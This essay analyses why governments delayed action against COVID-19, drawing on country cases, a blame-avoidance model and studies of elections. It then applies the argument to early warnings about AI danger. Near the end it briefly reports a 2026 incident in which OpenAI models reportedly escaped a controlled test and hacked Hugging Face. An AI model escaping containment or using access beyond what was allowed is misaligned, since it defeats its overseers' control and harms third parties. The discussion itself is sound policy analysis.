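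| Brazil | Presidency and Congress in October 2022 | Yes |
| China | None in which voters could remove the government | Did not depend on voters |
| Iran | Parliament on 21 February 2020, presidency in 2021 | No |
| South Korea | Parliament on 15 April 2020, presidency in 2022 | No |
| New Zealand | Parliament in September 2020 | Yes |

Mexico's president, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, could not run for re-election, because Mexican presidents serve a single six-year term. He still kept hugging supporters at public events in March 2020 and held up religious amulets at a press conference as his protection. In a video on 22 March, he told Mexicans who could afford it to keep taking their families to restaurants, because this would help the economy.

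López Obrador was therefore protecting the economy, or thought he was, even though he had no re-election campaign of his own. His party did face congressional elections in 2021, and he had promised a recall vote on whether he should finish his term. These weaker pressures may have influenced him. But if such pressures can make a term-limited president play down a virus, then term-limited presidents are a poor comparison group, and Pulejo and Querubín's method would understate how much elections matter. Otherwise, his conduct needs another explanation.

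Jair Bolsonaro could run again, but not until October 2022, more than two and a half years after Brazil's first case. That far from an election, Pulejo and Querubín's formula predicts restrictions less than 3 points looser than under a term-limited president. This difference is tiny compared with how strongly Bolsonaro opposed restrictions. He joined street protests against those imposed by state governors, and his speeches led some of his supporters to leave their homes.

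An approaching election cannot explain why Bolsonaro downplayed the virus, but his wish for re-election might. In a radio interview in mid-March 2020, he said that if the economy collapsed, his government would be finished too. He seems to have feared a recession long enough to ruin his whole term. A leader with that fear has an electoral motive throughout his presidency, and a study that measures only the effect of an election's timing will not detect it.

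Officials in Wuhan did not answer to voters, but they still kept bad news quiet. On 3 January police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the new illness. The city reported no new cases for much of the next two weeks, while local and provincial leaders gathered for annual political meetings. On 18 January, five days before the lockdown, one neighbourhood held a banquet for tens of thousands of families.

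Local officials in China depend for their careers on their superiors, who may punish them for problems or for announcing problems without permission. Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, said on state television on 27 January that he had needed authorisation before he could release information. This shifted blame to his superiors, but it also described the system fairly. Wuhan shows that leaders can downplay an outbreak without facing an election, but not whether elections make this more or less common, because a mayor in a democracy might have faced an angry press much sooner.

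Iran seems at first to be the clearest case of an approaching election making leaders act less. The government announced the country's first infections on 19 February, two days before a parliamentary election, and the two patients died the same day. Deaths usually come weeks after infection, so the virus must have been circulating for some time. After the vote, the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, accused hostile media of exaggerating the disease to keep people from the polls. On 24 February a deputy health minister, Iraj Harirchi, denied that the authorities were hiding deaths in the city of Qom, and the next day he announced that he had the virus himself.

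But Iran's leaders were not at much risk of losing. The authorities had disqualified thousands of candidates before the parliamentary election, and President Hassan Rouhani, who was in his second term, could not run in 2021. They needed a high turnout because they treated it as proof that the public supported the system. About 42% of eligible voters turned out, the lowest share in a parliamentary election since the 1979 revolution. The election may well have encouraged officials to stay quiet because they feared low turnout, but that is a different motive from the one Pulejo and Querubín tested. The timing also doesn't prove that officials knew about the outbreak much earlier, since they may not have been testing for it.

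South Korea acted early even though it had a parliamentary election on 15 April. Within a week of the first case on 20 January, health officials asked companies to develop tests, and they approved the first one on 4 February. By March the country was testing and tracing contacts on a scale few other countries could match. President Moon Jae-in still offered reassurance, telling business leaders on 13 February that the outbreak would soon be over. A few days later, officials discovered a very large cluster at a church in Daegu.

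Moon could not run again, but his party's control of parliament was at stake, and the approaching vote did not stop his government from acting quickly. The country's experience with MERS, another coronavirus, probably better explains the government's speed. A 2015 outbreak had killed 38 people there and exposed how badly prepared the authorities were.

South Korea also shows a problem with how all these studies measure action. It never ordered the whole population to stay at home, so it could score lower on the Stringency Index than countries that tested little and then had to lock down. In Murray and colleagues' data, it helps make countries with a near election look lax. Pulejo and Querubín's weak finding on tracing suggests that some governments facing voters chose tracing over closures. For those governments, a low score could mean that they had found a better way to control the virus.

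New Zealand is the hardest of the six to reconcile with the general claim. On 28 January 2020 its prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, announced an election for 19 September. She ran for re-election. Her government closed the border to most foreigners on 19 March and began one of the world's strictest lockdowns on 25 March, when the country had about 200 known cases and no deaths. Its position helped, because an island state with few infections could hope to eliminate the virus, and a short, successful lockdown would leave months of nearly normal life before the vote.

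None of the statistical findings implies that New Zealand should have been lax. Pulejo and Querubín's sample includes no country in Oceania, the vote was just beyond Murray and colleagues' six-month limit, and Grechyna found no easing in rich democracies with high trust, such as New Zealand. A closer test came in August, when the virus reappeared in Auckland, the largest city. Ardern put the city back under restrictions on 12 August, just over five weeks before the scheduled election, and then postponed the vote to 17 October. She would have been unlikely to reimpose restrictions if she had thought that voters would punish her mainly for closing businesses. She may have put public health first, or she may have judged that an uncontrolled outbreak would lose her more votes than another lockdown.

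## Whether leaders are blamed more for acting early than for acting late

A common explanation for slow governments is that most leaders, apparently unlike Ardern, expect voters to punish them for closing businesses. This view relies on a "blame asymmetry", in which a leader loses more support for taking costly action against a threat that turns out to be small than for acting too late on a real one.

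A leader who must decide before the facts are clear faces four possible outcomes:

| | The threat is severe | The threat is mild |
|---|---|---|
| **The leader acts early** | Voters see closed businesses and few deaths | Voters see closed businesses and few deaths |
| **The leader waits** | Voters see many deaths | Voters see nothing unusual |

If a leader acts early and the measures work, voters see few deaths, much as they would if the threat had never been real. Critics can then call the measures needless, and the leader can answer only with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Such estimates are easy to attack, as in the British argument over 23,000 lives. If the leader waits and the threat fades, few voters notice the decision to wait.

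### A model of the decision

Suppose early action causes a country 1 unit of harm and prevents 20 units if the threat is severe. If *p* is the chance of a severe threat, acting early benefits the country on average when 20 × *p* is greater than 1, which means *p* is above 5%.

The leader counts lost support instead. In this invented example he loses 4 for a false alarm and 1 for early action that proves right, since the closures annoy people even then. Waiting when the threat is severe brings blame worth 10, but half of it falls on advisers, local officials or foreign governments, so he loses 5. Waiting when the threat is mild costs him nothing. His expected loss is then

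- 1 × *p* + 4 × (1 − *p*) if he acts, and
- 5 × *p* if he waits.

He does better by acting only when

*p* > 4 / (4 + 5 − 1) = 50%.

For any chance between 5% and 50%, the country would gain from early action, but the leader would do better to wait. In January 2020, Whitty estimated a 10% chance of the reasonable worst case, which is within that range.

The threshold moves if the assumptions change:

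| Change to the example | The leader acts above |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| He bears all the blame for waiting | 31% |
| Early action that proves right gains him 4 instead of costing him 1 | 31% |
| Both of these changes | 22% |
| Half of his own blame for waiting arrives after he has left office | 73% |
| All of it arrives after he has left office | Never |

In the original example, the leader loses more for acting late (5) than for a false alarm (4), so the blame asymmetry doesn't hold for him, yet he still waits far too long. He would need to lose 77 for acting late, almost twenty times what he loses for a false alarm, for his threshold to fall to the country's 5%. Finding that voters punish lateness somewhat more than overreaction would therefore refute the blame asymmetry, but it wouldn't show that leaders have good incentives.

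The model leaves out conscience. A leader who cares about the deaths themselves, as most presumably do, will act sooner than it predicts.

### False alarms in 1976 and 2009

The political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians usually care more about avoiding blame than about claiming credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. His strategies for avoiding blame include passing the buck and finding a scapegoat. Deaths and closed businesses are both losses, so his argument doesn't settle whether voters punish leaders more for acting too early or too late. It suggests that leaders will prefer whichever error they can blame on someone else or on the virus.

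The American vaccination campaign of 1976 is the classic example of acting early on a false alarm. In February a soldier died at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, of a swine flu virus that scientists thought was related to the 1918 strain. Blood tests suggested that more than 200 soldiers had caught it. David Sencer, the director of the CDC, recommended vaccinating the whole country, and President Gerald Ford announced the campaign on 24 March. Vaccination began in October and reached more than 40 million people in about ten weeks. The government stopped it in December, after some of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The risk was about one extra case per 100,000 vaccinations, which would have been small compared with the danger of a pandemic, but no pandemic occurred.

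Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reconstructed the decision in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), which they wrote for the next administration. By their account, Ford's officials thought he could not reject Sencer's memo, because it would leak and he would be blamed if a pandemic followed. Fear of being blamed for acting too late pushed the president to act in an election year, based on a single outbreak at an army base.

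The memo made it hard for Ford to pass the blame to anyone else, because it was on paper and many people had seen it. By contrast, O'Brien warned Trump in a top-secret briefing in January 2020.

Ford lost the election on 2 November, six weeks before the vaccination campaign collapsed, so the worst of the failure came too late to affect his vote. Sencer lost his job the following February. An adviser who saw this might well hedge his next warning, which would make leaders slower to act even if voters never punished them for false alarms.

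Neustadt and Fineberg criticised the government for combining the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to give it to everyone, and for not setting a point at which it would reconsider if the virus failed to spread. They did not conclude that it should have done nothing. Making and storing the vaccine first would have let the government vaccinate people later if the virus spread, and would have cost much less if the alarm was false.

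In June 2009 the WHO declared a pandemic of another swine flu, H1N1. Laboratories eventually confirmed about 18,500 deaths, far fewer than many governments had prepared for. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused the WHO of spreading unjustified fear and causing governments to waste public money, and journalists reported that drug companies had paid some of its advisers. Fineberg chaired the committee that reviewed the WHO's conduct, which reported in 2011 that it had found no sign of commercial influence on the WHO's decisions.

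The critics also relied on a count that missed most of the deaths. In 2012 Fatimah Dawood and colleagues at the CDC estimated that the virus had killed between about 150,000 and 575,000 people worldwide in its first year. The pandemic was still milder than the WHO had feared, but it was much less of a false alarm than it had seemed in 2010.

In France the criticism fell on the health minister, Roselyne Bachelot. She had ordered 94 million doses of vaccine for a country of about 64 million people, because experts expected each person to need two. One turned out to be enough, and fewer than six million people got vaccinated. The government cancelled 50 million doses, and Bachelot was widely mocked. But she stayed in the cabinet and moved to another ministry in November 2010.

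The affair may have done more harm to France than to her. The country had over a billion protective masks in storage in 2009 and only about 117 million surgical masks for adults at the start of 2020. Some French politicians blame the ridicule for the decline, while others point to a later decision to make employers hold their own stocks.

All three episodes are famous because they went badly, so they are a poor guide to how often voters punish false alarms. Officials and ministers took much of the blame, and no head of government clearly lost office over them. The episodes may have had more effect on later leaders, as with Johnson's memory of BSE.

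Italy allows a broader test because the national government imposed restrictions on towns that the virus had barely reached. *Political alignment, centralisation, and the sense of government unpreparedness* compares approval ratings for mayors politically aligned with the national government and for other mayors, before and after the pandemic began. Where few people had died, aligned mayors' ratings fell by about 11% relative to the others', enough to take a mayor from 55% to 49%. The difference disappeared where many had died. The paper interprets this pattern as punishment for a response that was too strict.

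If so, it is good evidence that voters blame leaders for measures that seem needless where they live. But aligned mayors lost support mainly in places with lighter restrictions, whereas people angry about strictness should have been angriest where the rules were toughest. The likely reason is that the rules were toughest where the virus was worst, which would mean voters judged the rules against the danger they could see. With only 304 observations, the study cannot separate the effects of the rules from those of the virus very well.

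### What voters reward before and after a disaster

The model also assumes that a leader gets no credit for early action that proves right. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested a similar assumption using American spending on natural disasters. They matched federal spending in each of 3,141 counties or equivalent areas to the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, which the government pays after a disaster, from preparedness, such as flood protection and earthquake planning. They compared each county with itself over time to remove the effect of lasting differences between places.

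Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief spending. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. They estimate that each extra vote cost about $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, although they estimate that each dollar prevented about $7 of damage within a four-year term and about $15 in the long run. In line with these incentives, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

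Who received the money mattered much more than when it was spent. Payments to individuals, such as farmers who had lost their crops, won votes, but relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, did not. Healy and Malhotra could not tell whether voters would reward preparedness spending paid to individuals, because individuals received only 0.4% of it. Forgetting does not explain the results well, because relief in the last year before an election earned about as many votes as relief spread over three years. Nor does the possibility that another president gets the credit, because voters ignored even preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term.

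They also suggest, without having tested it directly, that voters cannot observe how bad a disaster would have been without the preparation. Early action in an epidemic creates the same difficulty.

Large disasters can change voters' minds for a while. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of California voters approved borrowing $4.1 billion for flood control. In New Orleans that year, 30% of residents put repairing the flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named flood protection as their top concern. Healy and Malhotra interpret this as fading interest. They are probably right, but the first poll also counted people's second choices, which exaggerates the drop.

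The estimated effect of preparation on the vote was slightly negative but too small to distinguish from zero, so it doesn't show that voters punish preparation. Building a levee also doesn't force businesses to close, as early action against a pandemic can. Healy and Malhotra's results support the assumption that correct early action earns a leader little or nothing, but not the heavy penalty that the model attaches to a false alarm.

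Politicians may also be wrong about what voters want. Legislators typically believe that voters care more about help after a disaster than about preparation. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises work by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), who found more public support for preparedness funding than earlier research had suggested. People may say in a survey that they value preparation but not consider it when they vote. But leaders act on the punishment they expect, so a mistaken belief about voters can delay them as much as a correct one.

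### The rally after the lockdowns

Support for governments in western Europe rose in March 2020, when they ordered everybody to stay at home. If voters punish leaders for burdensome measures, support should have fallen, because lockdowns demanded much more of people than levees do.

For *The effect of COVID‐19 lockdowns on political support*, Bol, Giani and colleagues (2020) surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 15 countries between 2 March and 3 April. Seven of the countries, including Britain, France, Italy and Spain, locked down during that month, so the researchers could compare people who happened to answer just before a lockdown with people who answered just after. The two groups were similar in age, education and political ideology.

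After a lockdown began, the share of survey respondents intending to vote for the party of the prime minister or president was about 4 percentage points higher. Trust in government and satisfaction with democracy each rose by about 3% of the survey's scale. Closing schools or workplaces had no such effect.

Support for leaders often jumps at the start of a national crisis whatever they do, which political scientists call the rally effect. Bol and colleagues doubt that it explains their result. They argue that if fear of the virus had made people support their leaders, support should have risen as the days passed and deaths mounted, but it did not clearly do so. They conclude that people understood why the lockdowns were necessary and rewarded the governments that ordered them.

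The test does not fully support that conclusion. The lockdown was probably when the crisis became real for many people, so it could have set off a rally by itself. Local elections in France fit this explanation. *How COVID-19 affects voting for incumbents* finds that sitting local governments won more votes in 2020 where the virus had spread most, even after allowing for their previous results. Mayors had little control over the epidemic, and these votes are hard to see as a reward for keeping it out.

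Either explanation counts against the claim that voters immediately punish strict measures. But the same figures weaken the incentive to act early. The British lockdown, which Hallett judged too late, is one of the seven in the study. If a leader gains about 4 points no matter when he locks down, he loses none of that gain by waiting another week. However, the study doesn't compare early lockdowns with late ones.

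The rally also varied greatly between countries. *‘Citizens’ Attitudes Under Covid19’, a cross-country panel survey of public opinion* followed 11 democracies and found that satisfaction with the government's handling of the virus was very high in Australia, New Zealand and Austria, middling in France, Italy and the United States, and low in Brazil and Poland. Bolsonaro got no lasting benefit from telling Brazilians that the disease was minor. But Poland's government had acted quickly, so speed did not guarantee approval.

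### Whether the virus cost Trump the election

The best-documented vote on a leader who had played down the virus was the 2020 U.S. presidential election. Trump's approval rating fell from 49% in late March 2020 to 38% at the end of June, according to Gallup figures cited in *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the 2020 U.S. Presidential Election* (Baccini, Brodeur and Weymouth, 2020). Nearly 60% of Americans disapproved of his response to the pandemic, and that share barely changed in the five months before the vote.

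Baccini and colleagues tested whether Trump's vote share fell more between 2016 and 2020 in counties with more COVID-19 cases. They studied 2,586 counties, comparing those within the same state and adjusting for age, race, education, jobs and other differences. For every 100 additional cases per 10,000 people, Trump's share fell by about 0.13 percentage points, but the result is only marginally significant.

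A simple comparison can mislead because Trump's supporters were less likely to take precautions, so cases would be higher in places that already favoured him. Baccini and colleagues therefore looked for differences in cases unrelated to politics. Meat-processing plants, which are cold, damp and crowded, had large outbreaks. When the researchers used the share of local workers in these plants to predict cases, the estimated loss rose to about 1.2 points per 100 cases.

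This larger estimate depends on meat plants affecting the vote only through infections. That is doubtful, because Trump issued an order in April 2020 to keep the plants open, which gave voters in those counties a particular reason to connect him with the outbreaks.

The average county had 244 cases per 10,000 people, so the two estimates imply that the virus lost Trump either about 0.3 points there, which is minor, or about 3 points, which could decide an election.

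Baccini and colleagues go on to claim that Trump would probably have won with only 5% fewer cases, and Global Labor Organization's *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the 2020 U.S. Presidential Election* repeats this in announcing the journal version. The working paper's own estimates do not support it. In the average county, 5% fewer cases means about 12 fewer per 10,000 people. Even on the larger estimate, that gives Trump

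12.2 × 0.0123 = 0.15 percentage points.

Yet the paper credits him with 63,299 more votes in Arizona, almost 2% of the roughly 3.4 million cast there. The error seems to be in the units. The formula multiplies cases by 0.0012 to get a fraction of all votes, but 0.0012 is the smaller estimate in percentage points. The resulting gain is a hundred times what that estimate implies and about ten times what the larger one implies.

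The corrected claim is weaker but not absurd. Biden won Wisconsin, the state that decided the election, by 0.63 points. If every voter Trump lost went to Biden, Trump needed about 0.32 points more to win the state. He would have gained that much with roughly 10% fewer cases under the larger estimate, but under the smaller one, removing every case from an average county would have gained him only 0.29 points.

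In *For many 2020 presidential election voters, economic concerns about COVID-19 restrictions trumped public health*, Algara, Amlani and colleagues (2022) found the opposite pattern for deaths. Trump did about half a point better in the counties with the most deaths overall, and nearly 3% better where deaths had risen fastest in the week before the election. They suggest that people in badly hit places feared new restrictions and liked his promise that there would be none. In their surveys, voters who worried about the economic cost of restrictions were more likely to support him, regardless of party.

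The result for the final week is hard to interpret as an effect of deaths on votes, because tens of millions of Americans had voted before those deaths occurred. More likely, deaths surged in counties that were already moving towards Trump. *Covid-19 and the 2020 presidential election* (Mitchell 2022) offers a different explanation for the overall pattern, which is that deaths slightly discouraged people from turning out for Biden.

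All these studies compare counties, so they cannot detect anger that rose equally everywhere. A person in a town with no cases could still watch the national death toll on television and blame the president. An article in The Conversation uses survey data to argue for such a nationwide effect. Voters who cared most about the economy still rated Trump highly in November, but they had become a minority because COVID-19 had replaced the economy as the main issue for millions of people. In the surveys by Algara and colleagues, about 60% of voters worried more that restrictions would end too soon than that they would last too long.

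Experiments suggest that blame does not always change how people vote. In *Being close to an election does not make health more politically relevant*, Acharya, Gerring and Reeves (2021) report that surveys in India, Britain and the United States near the start of the pandemic suggested voters were unlikely to punish or reward politicians for how they managed it. They repeated the American survey three weeks before the election. People were more likely to blame the government for letting the virus spread, but support for Trump stayed the same across the versions of the survey.

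Baccini and colleagues found no sign that Trump lost votes in the counties where unemployment had risen most. He may have played down the virus because he saw job losses as the main threat to his re-election, and this result casts doubt on that view. It doesn't mean that voters would forgive any recession, because the federal government had spent heavily to support incomes and voters may have blamed governors for the closures. The research also doesn't establish how many votes Trump lost through the virus.

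### Governments that acted early

Ardern's Labour Party won 50% of the vote in New Zealand's October 2020 election, up from 37% three years earlier, and the first single-party majority since the country changed its voting system in the 1990s. In South Korea, President Moon's party and its allied list won 180 of the 300 seats in parliament in April 2020.

Think Global Health compared these two elections with votes in Singapore, Poland and the Dominican Republic and concluded that a successful response may help a government, but that the benefit is uncertain and varies. The Dominican Republic had the worst outbreak in the Caribbean when it voted in July, and the governing party lost the presidency and both houses of Congress. Singapore's ruling party, in power since before independence, won again, but its share of the vote fell from about 70% to 61%.

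Five elections are too few to separate the effect of the virus from other influences. The Dominican governing party, for example, had held the presidency for 16 years and had recently split. Still, the results in New Zealand and South Korea are hard to reconcile with the idea that successful early action always looks like overreaction. Voters there could see what had happened in Italy and New York, which gave them some evidence of what their own governments had prevented. Nobody had such a comparison in 1976, because the swine flu virus did not spread anywhere. Leaders can expect more credit for stopping a danger early if it has already done visible harm elsewhere, and less if every country stops it or their own is the first to suffer.

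### Whether blame arrives in time

British voters were slow to punish the government for acting late. The Conservatives won a by-election in the old Labour seat of Hartlepool in May 2021, after more than 100,000 people in Britain had died of COVID-19. Breaking lockdown rules damaged Boris Johnson more than introducing them late, and he announced his resignation in July 2022 because of scandals that included parties in Downing Street during the lockdowns.

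The official judgment on the delay took much longer. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (2026), the government set up the Inquiry in June 2022. Hallett's findings on political decisions came out five years and eight months after the first lockdown and more than three years after Johnson left office. Labour had won the 2024 election by then, so when ministers replied in March 2026 and accepted that there had been a failure to respond quickly enough, they were describing their opponents' record.

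In the model, blame that comes after a leader has left office gives him no incentive to act. Real leaders also care about their reputations, and Johnson clearly did, since he wrote a statement of more than 200 pages and attacked the report when it appeared. The prospect of an inquiry may discourage a leader who cares how history will judge him from delaying, but it is a weak incentive when newspapers, colleagues and business owners will react to a closure the same day.

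In September 2021, a special French court for ministers placed Agnès Buzyn, health minister at the start of the pandemic, under formal investigation for endangering lives. France's highest court of appeal annulled that decision in January 2023. Within 12 years, one French health minister had been mocked for buying too much vaccine and another had faced a criminal investigation for doing too little.

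If governments published warnings as they received them, leaders would be blamed sooner for ignoring them. A leader who ignored a public estimate of 520,000 possible deaths would have had to defend that choice in February, not after an inquiry found the briefing. Britain began publishing SAGE's advice only on 29 May 2020. Hallett recommended that governments routinely publish technical advice as early as possible in an emergency. The Cabinet Office replied that SAGE's papers will appear "as and when appropriate", and that sharing advice can sometimes lead to harmful outcomes. There may be good reasons to withhold a particular document, but the decision remains with the people whom early publication would embarrass.

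Opinion has moved against the lockdowns. Johnson wrote in 2023 that he had noticed people increasingly criticising them as the pandemic receded in public memory, and he accepted that critics were right about lost schooling, economic damage and missed medical appointments. In New Zealand, Auckland spent more than three months under lockdown in late 2021, and protesters occupied the grounds of parliament the next February. Labour's share of the vote fell to 27% in 2023, after Ardern had resigned. High inflation and housing costs also hurt the party, so the lockdowns can explain only part of the fall.

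Election results for American governors show little sign of a large backlash. Ron DeSantis of Florida, who argued that lockdowns harmed working-class people for the benefit of those who could work from home, won re-election in 2022 by about 19 points. But Gretchen Whitmer of Michigan, whose stay-at-home order Trump had attacked with the tweet "LIBERATE MICHIGAN!", also won, by more than 10. Steve Sisolak of Nevada, whose state had closed its casinos, was the only sitting governor to lose that November.

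Much of the later criticism concerns how long and how severe the restrictions were, rather than how early they began. If Hallett is right that earlier measures might have shortened or avoided the British lockdown, some of the anger at lockdowns is about the consequences of delay, though few of the people who feel it would describe it that way. A future leader who takes this anger as a warning against overreaction will be inclined to wait, which may make another lockdown necessary.

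## Whether the same incentives would apply to signs of AI danger

In mid-2020 several people who work on AI safety asked whether governments would treat early signs of danger from artificial intelligence as they had treated the early signs of COVID-19. They argued by analogy, because no AI system had yet done comparable harm. Later incidents and surveys have added a little evidence, but both sides still rely mostly on argument.

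### The argument from COVID-19 to AI

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, made the case in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). In a slow takeoff, very powerful AI develops over years, and weaker systems show problems first. Krakovna used a definition by Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. That means growth of about 19% a year, which is slow only compared with a fast takeoff.

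A slow AI takeoff might be safer because governments could learn from problems with weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that the danger was serious. Krakovna argued that governments had these advantages with COVID-19 and mostly wasted them. They had dealt with SARS but did not adapt its lessons to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western governments had at least a month's warning while the virus spread in China, but most did not use it to stock protective equipment or build up testing. She thought this was a bad sign for AI, because these steps were cheap and experts understood the danger well, while the danger from AI is harder to picture.

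Agreement about the danger also came late, with people still comparing the virus to flu in March. Acting in time meant acting before most people agreed, which risked looking like panic, while dismissing the danger looked prudent. Krakovna expected the same with AI. In the discussion that followed, she wrote that if every home had a robot, some people would worry more, and others would point out that their own robot had not tried to take over the world.

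Krakovna called the post fairly speculative and concluded that, without more competent institutions, a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one. *Coronavirus as a test run for X-risks*, from the same summer, similarly criticised western European governments for being unwilling to commit to a strategy and accept its downsides. Krakovna was slightly more hopeful when she reviewed her argument after the Omicron variant appeared. Britain had delayed locking down against the earlier Alpha variant because ministers did not want to cancel Christmas, but she believed governments had generally acted faster on Omicron. This suggests that practice may help governments respond, at least to dangers similar to the last one they faced.

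Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, was more pessimistic. He expected AI risk to become politicised, so that a dangerous system would easily find human allies to obstruct any response. He thought that creating competent institutions would then require sweeping reform of democratic politics, and that people would already have found any easy reforms.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds, in a survey of seven countries, that neither political ideology nor trust in government predicted whether people thought AI needed regulation. Support was higher among those who saw AI as a high risk and those who knew more about it. This is some evidence that AI regulation is not yet a partisan issue. But the question was very general, and people who agree that AI "requires regulation" may still divide by party over a particular law that burdens them. American states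 split by party over COVID-19 restrictions, although nearly everyone would have agreed beforehand that a government should respond to an epidemic. The survey estimate also pools all the countries, which could hide a divide in one of them.

### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, who then edited a newsletter on AI safety research, agreed that governments should have handled the pandemic better but doubted that they would fail in the same way with AI. Institutions took about two months to act, from mid-January to mid-March. That was too slow for a virus, but he expected them to have several years in a slow takeoff, where AI advances gradually. He admitted that AI might never produce a crisis that pushes governments to decide quickly.

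Extra time helps less if leaders use it to wait. A leader who gives later losses a tenth of their full weight acts about ten days late in an epidemic that doubles every three days. If the danger from AI doubled once a year, a rate chosen only for illustration, the same leader would wait more than three years. The slower a danger grows, the longer such a leader delays. When another reader questioned the analogy, Krakovna said she thought the response in early 2020 was more like a takeoff lasting months. She thought a slow takeoff was better compared to the long period before 2020, when experts had warned of a coronavirus outbreak and most governments had not stocked up.

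Shah also thought the pandemic had produced more new problems than AI would. For example, countries could no longer buy masks from places without an epidemic, and American officials had no experience of long stay-at-home orders. The main worry about AI is misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Shah expected the effects of misalignment to get much worse as systems became more powerful, but its causes to stay much the same, so researchers could study those causes in weaker systems.

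Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, the forum hosting the debate, found this extremely surprising. He also denied that new problems explained the failures of 2020, citing American regulators who hampered wider testing, health agencies that made misleading statements, and governments that waited three weeks to lock down when simple arithmetic showed that they needed to act sooner. Krakovna agreed that anyone planning for a respiratory pandemic could have foreseen the shortage of masks. Shah conceded that governments had mishandled known problems too, and edited his comment to say so. His concession matters for incentives because it means that understanding a danger well is not enough to make governments act on it.

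Shah maintained his other objections, including that people choose whether to build and release an AI system. Developers can fix a dangerous system or keep it from the public, whereas governments can only limit the damage from a new virus. He said he would be pretty pessimistic if the plan were to notice failures in very powerful systems and then mobilise. Krakovna replied that governments can also prevent some pandemics by reducing contact with wild animals and making laboratories safer. Shah accepted that these measures make pandemics less likely but doubted that they could eliminate them.

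Shah is right that prevention offers more with AI. But it is politically unrewarding, since Healy and Malhotra found that American voters gave presidents no detectable credit for preparing for disasters. Prevention also depends heavily on companies. Arnold expected some to be as cautious as New Zealand and Singapore had been, and others to lack the internal support to slow down.

### Whether an incident would move governments

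People who expect governments to eventually act on AI danger often put their hopes in a "warning shot", a warning sign that does real but limited harm. *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (Nate Soares, 2022) uses COVID-19 to argue against this hope. Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous. In early 2021 he had urged others to treat the pandemic as practice and seek a ban on gain-of-function research, experiments that can make viruses more dangerous. He judged that campaigners had achieved approximately nothing, even though few people had any stake in this research and a pandemic had just killed millions. He expected AI to be a much harder case because the economic interests behind it are enormous and the argument for catastrophe is more abstract.

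Soares's example is less clear-cut now. In May 2025, Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for the most dangerous experiments of this kind while officials wrote new rules. The pause came five years late and fell far short of the global ban Soares had in mind, but governments did not ignore the issue permanently.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied to Soares that COVID-19 is only one example, and that governments can fail at one task and succeed at a harder one. Another reply cited the slow spread of nuclear weapons. Kaj Sotala recalled research by Anders Sandberg suggesting that things are easy to ban if nobody really wants them, such as chemical weapons and the CFC gases that damaged the ozone layer. By that standard, advanced AI would be very hard to ban. Shah thought that a warning shot would matter mainly by persuading AI companies and researchers to do more safety work, whatever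 governments did.

Disasters have sometimes produced fast agreement. The Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986 led to two international conventions within five months, during the Cold War. Fallout had crossed borders, everyone knew which reactor it came from, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed to draft the texts. The conventions covered warning other countries and sending help, but did not restrict reactors. By contrast, governments agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty and needed more than three years to finish it.

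*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 analysis that supports halting frontier AI development, lists the conditions an incident must meet to succeed where COVID-19 largely failed. It would have to be sudden, shocking and unexpected, and people would have to blame AI for it and turn against further development. A cyberattack could easily fail the last condition, because victims might demand better AI for defence. The analysis concludes that quite plausibly no incident will meet every condition in time. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, likewise calls it a fantasy that small disasters will bring AI safety campaigners easy support.

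People disagreed about whether an incident disclosed by OpenAI in July 2026 was a warning shot. The company's models had escaped a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, quote Peter Wallich, a former official at Britain's AI Security Institute, who considered it a clear warning shot. Jake Williams, a security researcher, strongly suspected an ordinary control failure in OpenAI's laboratory. The writer Gwern had predicted this kind of disagreement in 2023, in a comment quoted under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*. He argued that a warning shot is a conclusion, not an observation, so others can see the same event as a minor bug. Several incidents together may be harder to dismiss, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge told Kahn and Forlini that American regulators had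 already had more than one such moment.

*Warning shots*, an essay in the newsletter *The Real AI*, argues more optimistically that politicians could usually wait for a disaster before acting because their own lives were not clearly at risk. Advanced AI could kill them too, the essay says, so once they understand this they should treat it like a possible war. Its main precedent is nuclear weapons, whose power governments grasped before anyone had detonated one. But those governments responded by racing to build the bomb. COVID-19 also suggests that personal danger affects only leaders who believe in it, since Johnson shook hands in a hospital in March 2020 and was in intensive care a month later.

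### Who pays for early action, and when

Lockdowns burdened almost every household from the first day. Delaying an AI system, or making its developer test it first, would cost a few companies and their investors a great deal, while most other people would only go without a product they had never used. A leader would therefore have less public anger to fear than in 2020 and would be less likely to discount a warning. This applies only to modest measures, because a halt to all advanced AI development could also hurt pension savings and the many firms that had planned on that development continuing.

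The timing gives leaders less incentive to act early on AI than they had on COVID-19. An earlier lockdown would have reduced deaths within about a month, whereas restraining AI might prevent a disaster many years away. Any blame for waiting would then come after the leader had left office.

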